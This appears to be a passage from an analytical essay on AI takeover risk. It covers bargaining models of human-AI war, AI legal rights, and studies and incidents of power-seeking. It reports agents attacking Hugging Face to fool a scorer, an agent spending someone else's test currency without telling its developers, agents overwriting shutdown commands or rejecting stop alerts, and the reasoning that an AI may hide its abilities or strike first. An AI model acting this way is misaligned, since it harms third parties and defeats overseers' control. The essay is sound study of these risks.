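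Suppose an AI has a chance p of winning a war that would destroy a share d of all resources, and that the winner takes everything left. On average, the two sides can expect these shares:

AI's expected share = p × (1 − d)

people's expected share = (1 − p) × (1 − d)

These add up to 1 − d, so the two sides can divide the remaining d between them and both do better than they would by fighting. Salib and Goldstein give an example in which each side has an even chance of winning and war destroys 20 percent of resources. Each side can expect 40 percent from war, so both prefer any deal that gives each of them more than that. The other rows of the table use invented numbers:

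| AI's chance of winning | Resources destroyed | AI's expected share from war | People's expected share from war | What people get in a deal both sides prefer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 40% | 40% | 40–60% |
| 90% | 20% | 72% | 8% | 8–28% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 99.8% | 0.1% | 0.1–0.2% |

Every row allows a deal, but people get very little if the AI is almost certain to win and would lose little in a takeover. Even a small share could be enough to live on, though. Earth receives less than one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so if people could make an AI with a linear goal lose even slightly more than that in a takeover, it would rather leave Earth its light and keep the rest. People would avoid extinction but would still be disempowered, because they would have given up almost all their influence over the future.

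Even an AI that would otherwise attempt a takeover with very little chance of success could prefer a deal if people offered it a large enough share of the future and each side trusted the other to keep the agreement.

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* summarizes Fearon's two main reasons why such deals fail. Each side may have private information about its strength and determination, and a reason to misrepresent it, or the two sides may be unable to make credible promises to each other. The essay is about war between states racing to build superintelligence, but Goldstein applies the same model to war between people and AI systems.

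Goldstein thinks disagreements about who would win are especially likely in this case. It is hard to measure what AI systems can do, a war with them would involve new kinds of weapons, and they may interpret the same evidence differently from people. Suppose the AI thinks it has a 70 percent chance of winning, while people think they have a 60 percent chance. If war would destroy 20 percent of resources, the AI expects 56 percent from fighting and people expect 48 percent. These add up to more than 100 percent, so no division can satisfy both sides. In general, if a is the AI's estimate of its chance of winning and h is people's estimate of theirs, there is no deal when:

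(a + h) × (1 − d) > 1

The sides might try to avoid this by sharing what they know. But if an AI had found a flaw in human defenses, revealing it would let people fix it. Each side also has a reason to exaggerate its strength to get a better deal, so neither can simply believe the other. Salib and Goldstein would deny AI systems a general right to privacy, partly because people need to know how capable the systems are.

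Goldstein also considers limits that enemies sometimes observe in war, such as sparing civilians or staying within certain borders. These limits often depend on both sides having something similar to protect. An AI might have no cities or civilians, so it would be less clear what each side should spare in return for the other's restraint. Goldstein suggests making AI systems more like people in this respect, perhaps by giving them territory. That might help contain a war, but it would also give the AI systems a base to fight from.

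### When one side expects to grow much stronger

A deal can fail even if both sides know exactly how strong they are. Suppose an AI has a 30 percent chance of winning a war today but will have an 80 percent chance next year, and war would destroy 20 percent of the resources. If people fight now, they can expect to end up with 56 percent of the original resources. If they wait, the AI could expect 64 percent from war, so it will refuse any deal that leaves people with more than 36 percent. People therefore have a reason to attack now.

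The AI would gladly promise people 60 percent forever, because the remaining 40 percent is more than the 24 percent it can expect from a war today. But once it was stronger, it could do better by breaking the promise. People know this, so the two sides fight even though both would have preferred the deal.

If we ignore whatever the two sides would gain in the meantime, people have a reason to attack when the AI's chance of winning will rise by more than:

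d/(1 − d)

If war would destroy 20 percent of resources, people gain by attacking now only when the AI's chance of winning would otherwise rise by more than 25 percentage points. If an attack would destroy only 1 percent, a rise of just over one point is enough. People can therefore deal with a weak AI by switching it off, since they lose little and avoid having to bargain with a stronger system later. But an AI that expects people to reason this way has a motive to hide its abilities until attacking it would destroy a lot, or to strike first.

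Historians sometimes explain the First World War and the war between Athens and Sparta in this way. Goldstein thinks the danger is greater with AI because its capabilities may increase suddenly as companies add data and computing power, or as systems improve themselves. His remedies include capping increases in AI capabilities and measuring those capabilities better. He also suggests letting AI systems take part in democratic institutions, either as citizens of existing countries or in a state of their own.

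Advanced AIs might also be able to make promises that people can't. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026) considers this possibility for AIs that bargain with one another. If an AI could prove that it would still keep an agreement after it became stronger, people would have less reason to attack it early. But people would have to understand the proof, and they have no similar way to guarantee their own behavior. AIs that could trust one another but not people might make a deal that left people out.

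### Would these rights make people safer?

Salib and Goldstein expect trade to make both sides more willing to wait, because each would lose future gains by attacking. But trade could also strengthen the AI, which could spend its earnings on weapons, political influence or research to improve itself, then attack once it no longer needed people.

Salib and Goldstein want AI systems to have legal duties as well as rights. An AI might have to report how it used its computers, and the law might forbid it from improving its own abilities without human oversight. An AI with property and contracts would have something to lose, so courts could punish it with fines or bans on certain kinds of trade. Salib and Goldstein would base the penalty on how useful the violation was for gaining uncontrollable power, because waiting until the violation caused harm might make it too late to punish anyone.

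People could also ensure that an AI has much to lose from conflict. An off switch that worked only some of the time would still make an attack riskier, and so would a system that could cripple advanced chip production in an emergency. Such a threat has to be credible, however, and an AI that thought it could disable the system first might see the system as another reason to act quickly.

Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, opposes giving AI systems any rights. In a Guardian interview quoted in *Thanks to Rights-Balancing, We Don't Need to Choose Between AI Rights and Human Safety* (2026), he warns that such rights would eventually mean people weren't allowed to shut the systems down. The essay replies that human rights law balances the rights of different groups without requiring one group to give up everything for another.

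The reply shows that a law could give AI systems some rights and still allow people to shut down a dangerous one. But the proposal can't fully avoid Bengio's worry. Salib and Goldstein want AI systems to be able to sue if people deliberately destroy them, because otherwise any offer people made could amount to a threat. The more freely people can shut a system down, the less its contracts are worth to it, but if people must first prove that the system is dangerous, they may act too late.

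Salib and Goldstein answer that rights would make little difference for AI systems that people can easily control, or for systems so powerful that they have no reason to trade. For systems in between, their model implies that war is almost certain without rights, so at worst, granting rights would only delay it. They acknowledge that the delay could make the war worse, because the AI might be much stronger by then, but they would still rather grant rights too early than too late.

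This recommendation depends heavily on the assumption that war would otherwise be almost certain. If people could keep such systems under control for several years by monitoring and replacing them, giving them property and legal protection might increase the danger during those years. If people were already losing control, an enforceable deal could be worth the risk, provided the AI still had enough to gain from it.

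## Whether AI systems pursue the power that would be useful to them

People often pass up things that would be useful to them, because they also care about something else or because taking them never occurs to them. If AI systems are similar, one could have a strong reason to seek extreme power and never try to get it. Models of trade and war usually exclude this possibility by assuming that an AI does whatever serves its goals best.

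### Turning down a useful gain

Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank, even though he could use the money, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. He may sometimes compromise on these values, but he wouldn't abandon them even for a large gain.

A slightly misaligned AI, like the one that overvalued green tea, could still have these scruples, so Thorstad asks why anyone should expect misalignment severe enough to remove them.

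Developers may reward the wrong thing. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an agent for seeing fewer dry tomatoes, and it learned to put a bucket over its head instead of watering them. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines people asking a superintelligence to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and the system giving everyone on Earth tumors within weeks because that is the fastest way to test its drugs.

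An agent can also learn a goal that works well in training but badly elsewhere. One agent that learned to open chests with keys also came to value the keys, and in places with plenty of keys it collected them and ignored the chests. People might not notice a bad goal, because large models are hard to interpret and an AI that wanted to disempower humanity would have strong reason to hide it.

Thorstad accepts that all of this happens to some degree, but he doesn't think it amounts to severe misalignment. Many of the examples involve very simple systems, while language models understand well what people mean and what is morally wrong. He asked GPT-4o, which he describes as far from the best model, to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It listed sensible strategies. When he asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumors,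 it refused and gave the right moral reasons.

This shows that GPT-4o knows the right answer, but it is weaker evidence about what a model will do in the middle of a difficult task. In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked another company's computers. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents joined in even though they recognized that the attack was unethical. The attack did far less harm than disempowering humanity would, so the same agents might still refuse to do that.

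### Habits in place of goals

Thorstad's argument assumes that an AI weighs its goals against each other, but an AI might not work like that. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung discuss the view that an AI's behavior could come from many competing habits, each triggered by particular situations.

This view draws on model-free reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from experience which actions tend to lead to reward in which situations. The reward changes the system's parameters, but getting reward needn't become the system's goal. Much of what people do quickly and automatically may work in a similar way. For example, someone who reaches for his phone whenever it buzzes isn't maximizing anything. An AI made up of such habits might gather resources in the kinds of situation where doing so had been rewarded before, but it would have no overall goal that gave it a reason to keep gathering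 more.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that a system trained this way could still plan. "Model-free" describes only how training changes the system, and a neural network can learn to plan if planning earns rewards. Planning also works better than fixed habits on unfamiliar tasks, so they expect any AGI to be able to plan. It could then work out for itself that power is useful.

They add that even an AI that couldn't plan might have dangerous habits, because training selects habits that get results. If taking control often helped during training, the AI could end up with a tendency to do it. They suggest that some people would take over the world if they could do so safely, perhaps because those people had learned that power over others tends to get them what they want.

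The reply about planning shows that habits don't rule out power-seeking, but an AI may recognize that power is useful and still not choose it. The reply about selection implies that an AI will seek the kinds and amounts of power that worked in training. No training task has involved disempowering humanity, so a habit could lead an AI to do that only if it carried over to a situation very unlike the ones that produced it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung concede that systems driven by habits may be less drawn to extreme forms of power-seeking, though they say nobody has confirmed this in complex environments.

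Habits could also make an AI seek power when it has no good reason to. Taylor (2026), in *Misguided power-seeking*, argues that training can give models a preference for power that doesn't depend on its usefulness. Models also have very uneven abilities. A low chance of success deters only an AI that takes it into account, so a model that is excellent at hacking but poor at judging whether a larger plan makes sense could do serious damage in a takeover attempt that is bound to fail.

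### Measuring what a task doesn't need

Researchers often measure power-seeking indirectly. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes agents that sometimes cheated at chess by changing the position on the board, especially after they were told they couldn't win by normal play. In another test, models told to shut themselves down while working through a series of math problems sometimes overwrote the shutdown command. But an agent that only wanted to win its game or finish its problems might do the same, without any interest in more power than that required.

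*Human Values Matter* (2026) studies a simulated community of agents that can attack one another for resources. It classes an attack as self-preservation if the attacker needs the resources to survive, and as power-seeking if the attacker already has enough.

Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026), in *SysAdmin*, applied a similar test to realistic work. They had seven language models administer a computer in an isolated environment, and looked for anything a model acquired beyond the minimum it needed for each task. For example, one task was to create an account that let an auditor read certain files. A model that also gave itself unrestricted access to the whole machine would be seeking power. No task required such steps, but the extra access might look helpful.

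Each of the seven models worked through ten tasks in a row, ten times under each of four sets of instructions, for 2,800 attempts in total. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the seven, also judged the attempts. It flagged 51 as power-seeking, and people who checked those agreed on 40, or 1.4 percent of the total. After this correction, the rates for individual models ranged from zero to 5.6 percent. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate, and it often started on later tasks before anyone asked it to. Azarm and colleagues attribute much of this to confusion rather than strategy.

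Some of the instructions warned the model that it would be terminated if it passed fewer than 70 percent of its tests. The warning didn't increase power-seeking overall, but Claude Opus 4.6 responded to it by going back to fix tasks it had failed, openly explaining that its score had slipped to 69 percent.

These low rates are reassuring for anyone using the models to run a server, but they are weak evidence of restraint. An agent has little use for extra power if all it has to do is set up an account, so even a ruthless one might have behaved the same way. The tasks were also short, with at most 25 steps each, which left little time for extra access to become useful.

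The harder tasks are more informative. Models sought power in 8.7 percent of the attempts that took 16 to 20 steps, compared with 1.0 percent of those that took five or fewer. Grok 4 Fast, the model that never sought power, usually gave up on difficult tasks after four or five steps. It completed no more than 43 percent of its tasks under any set of instructions, but it never cheated.

Azarm and colleagues scored refusals to stop separately. Partway through the task, they sent the models a security alert with the correct code, telling them to abandon it. GPT-5.2 refused in about 40 percent of runs, and Opus 4.6 rejected between 60 and 70 percent of the alerts. This looks like the resistance to shutdown that Omohundro predicted, but the models claimed that the alerts were fake. Opus 4.6 argued that somebody had stolen the code, and pointed out that the alert hadn't come through the channel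 reserved for the system's operators. A careful human administrator might have been suspicious too. Still, people trying to stop an AI in an emergency would have the same problem whether it refused out of caution or to pursue its goal.

### Whether reinforcement learning makes it worse

If training on results produces power-seeking habits, they should become more common as training continues. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, tested this on OLMo-3-7B-Think, a model whose developers had released copies saved at different stages of its training. The model learned first from examples, then from comparisons between better and worse answers, and finally through reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for solutions that a program could check, such as answers to math problems.

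The researchers gave 16 of the saved copies the same 76 prompts, on subjects like avoiding shutdown, making copies of itself and hiding unwanted behavior. GPT-4o judged whether each response contained the kind of reasoning that instrumental convergence predicts. The table shows some of the results:

| Stage of training | Responses with such reasoning | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| After learning from examples | 25.0% | 15.8–35.5% |
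| After learning from comparisons | 38.2% | 27.6–48.7% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% | 34.2–57.9% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4% | 13.2–31.6% |
| Final model | 11.8% | 5.3–19.7% |

The rate rose early in the reinforcement learning and then fell well below where it started. In preliminary results for a larger version of the model, it fell from 35.5 percent after learning from examples to 22.4 percent at the end. The early peak is less certain than the later fall, because a second judge agreed with GPT-4o on only 55 percent of the responses at step 200, compared with 88 percent for the final model. Alparslan and colleagues also limited each response to 1,024 tokens (short pieces of text), which may have cut off some reasoning before the model reached a decision.

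The study counts against the idea that reinforcement learning always makes models more inclined to seek power. But it measured what the model wrote rather than what it did, and solving a math problem doesn't usually require more computers or influence. Training in which acquiring such things helps a model earn its reward could still make it more inclined to seek power.

Research on cheating suggests that a model's behavior depends heavily on what its training rewards. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), researchers trained two models on programming tasks, then gave them problems with contradictory tests that they could pass only by cheating. After ordinary training, the models cheated on 0.5 and 6.4 percent of one set of these problems. After training that rewarded cheating, they cheated on 52 and 13 percent. Cheating isn't the same as acquiring power, but a tendency to acquire power might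 depend on rewards in a similar way. If so, developers would have to notice when a model had earned its reward by taking something it shouldn't have, which gets harder as tasks get longer.

*Let It Flow* (2025), a report on the training of a model called ROME, describes how the agent began mining cryptocurrency during reinforcement learning without being prompted to. It diverted some of the processors its developers had provided. The report calls this an "instrumental side effect" of the training. The case comes closer than most to acquisition beyond the needs of a task, because money is useful for almost anything. But showing that the agent wanted money would require evidence that it tried to keep or spend what it mined. Without that, it could have been repeating something from its training data. In either case, diverting some processors is very far from extreme accumulation.

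### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a test of how well AI systems can exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to work in isolation. According to METR, about 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Roughly 95 percent of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

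The test's developers had accidentally made many of its problems impossible to solve in the permitted way. Within hours, the agents found another way to produce the right answers. But they believed that an automated scorer would read the records of their work and reject any answer they had gotten by cheating, so they spent the next few days trying to fool it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI wasn't actually checking the records, so the agents could have passed by handing in the answers.

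During the attack, the agents gained access to outside computers, administrator rights over one of OpenAI's internal systems, and the help of hundreds of other agents. Bostrom's thesis predicts that agents will want things like these, but METR found that these agents mostly wanted them in order to pass a test. They were therefore acquiring power for a specific task, even though they went much further than the task allowed.

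Passing a test is a bounded goal, like buying a stick of gum, but it was less harmless here because the agents couldn't achieve it by acceptable means. According to OpenAI's figures, cited in Xakep's *OpenAI опубликовала официальный отчет об июльском взломе Hugging Face* (2026), a Russian news report, 198 of the 898 problems had never been solved by any of the company's models. Those 198 accounted for 93 percent of the agents' discussions.

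The takeover inequality helps explain this. An agent given an impossible problem gets nothing by following the rules, so N is 0. If it also gets nothing when it cheats and fails, F is 0 too. Its break-even probability is then 0, so any chance of success makes cheating worthwhile. A bounded goal is reassuring only if the agent can achieve it in an acceptable way or is willing to give up, as Grok 4 Fast was.

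However, some agents acted as if they cared about more than their own scores. They ran experiments that would help the group but were likely to make them fail their own problem, and other agents pressured them to do so. METR mentions one researcher's suggestion that the agents had learned to collaborate during training, but it didn't investigate this. If the suggestion is right, that habit may help explain why more than 90 percent of the 533 agents already well established on the message board joined the attack.

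METR's investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and had far more material than they could read. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze it, and couldn't rule out that a model involved in the attack had misled them about it. They had also agreed not to look into whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* notes that some of the agents later turned to OpenAI's own systems, but this happened after the period METR examined.

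### From a high score to a takeover

Researchers disagree on how much the attack reveals about the risk of a takeover. *Are we existentially threatened by the type of AI*, a post on the Alignment Forum written before METR published its findings, describes the agents as "score-seeking". They tried to get a high score on their current task regardless of side effects, but didn't seem to have a long-term plan. The post considers this less dangerous than a hidden ambition shared by every copy of a model, because score-seekers are less likely to sabotage safety research or to mind getting caught afterwards.

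The post argues that a much more capable score-seeker could still attempt a takeover. Even if people were happy to give it a high score, the most reliable way of getting one would eventually be to disempower them, so that nobody could take it away. This resembles Bostrom's argument about the AI that keeps checking its 32 paperclips, and it has the same weakness. Attempting a takeover would have to put the score at less risk than leaving people in charge would. An AI that cared only about its current task would also have to finish the takeover before the task ended. (Some of the ExploitGym agents ran for several days, so this could be a fairly long time.)

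The post also guesses that OpenAI had never rewarded its models for breaking into other companies to cheat on a test. If that is right, the attack went well beyond what the models had learned to do, and unfamiliarity may not stop a future model from attempting a takeover. But the test was about breaking into computers, so the attack may not have been such a big step. Agents had also been leaving each other unauthorized messages during training since May, so at least part of their behavior wasn't new.

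Ajeya Cotra's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) is more alarming. Cotra was one of METR's investigators, but she writes in a personal capacity. Six months earlier, the typical publicly known case of cheating involved a single agent that edited a test or looked up the answers. She feels that the attack is more than halfway from that kind of cheating to a full takeover. She thinks that within six months, agents will probably be able to set up a hidden operation inside an AI company. They could then bring newer models into it and weaken the systems meant to detect it, until they controlled the company's work on AI. By that time, governments and armies might depend on the same models.

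Nobody can measure the distance to a takeover, so Cotra's "more than halfway" is best read as a statement of how worried she is. Her path to takeover also requires the agents to have a goal that outlasts their tasks. The agents in July worked together across many separate runs and aimed to make the whole group more capable, which is closer to having such a goal. But they were trying to fool a scorer, and Cotra says they didn't try very hard to hide from people. None of them could have disempowered humanity, so their not trying is weak evidence about what more capable agents would do.

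### Smaller tasks and agents that stopped

Agents have also overstepped to get much smaller things. Engadget's *An OpenAI research agent 'stole' test Ethereum to finish a coding task* describes an agent that, in June 2026, needed a small amount of a test currency to pay a fee, but OpenAI hadn't given it any. The agent found someone else's account that held enough, spent the currency, and didn't tell OpenAI where it had come from. It reasoned that the currency was worthless and that its owner had abandoned it. The agent took the currency only to complete its task.

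Even the modest goal of finding out which entrance to Chengdu Zoo most people use gave some AI agents a reason to seek access that nobody had granted them. Mint's *Rogue Chinese bots* describes how they probed a mapping service's systems and tried to get around its protections. Researchers found no evidence that they got into anything private. Tencent, whose cloud platform the agents were running on, confirmed that they were part of an evaluation of other companies' models.

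In October 2026, the testing company Trajectory Labs asked agents for the official answers to math problems that didn't exist, and repeatedly told them never to give up. According to Geekweek's *Niewinny asystent?*, a Polish news report, about 40 agents tried to break into the website of Epoch AI, the research organization behind the math benchmark, and some pretended to be its employees. Trajectory Labs says the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which Epoch AI hasn't confirmed. The agents sought access only to get the answers. Their persistence is less surprising than the ExploitGym agents' because they were told not to stop, but the case shows that an impossible task and an order to keep trying can have much the same effect as a dangerous goal.

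A few agents have held back. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, in a copy posted on LessWrong, describes an agent that decided not to take part in the attack on Hugging Face because it considered the attack malicious. *The Hugging Face Incident*, an anonymous guide to the attack, reports that at least 20 agents asked themselves whether to join the attack or other cheating. Three considered warning people, but there is no evidence that any of them did.

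Mint's *If AI is getting harder to control* describes an unreleased Anthropic model that was carrying out an attack in what it took to be a simulation. It stopped when it recognized that its target was a real organization. Anthropic called this a positive sign but said it needed to do more tests. The model may have shown the kind of restraint that Thorstad describes, giving up something useful to avoid harming others. It may also have stopped because attacking a real organization was no longer part of its task, in which case it wouldn't have given up anything it wanted.
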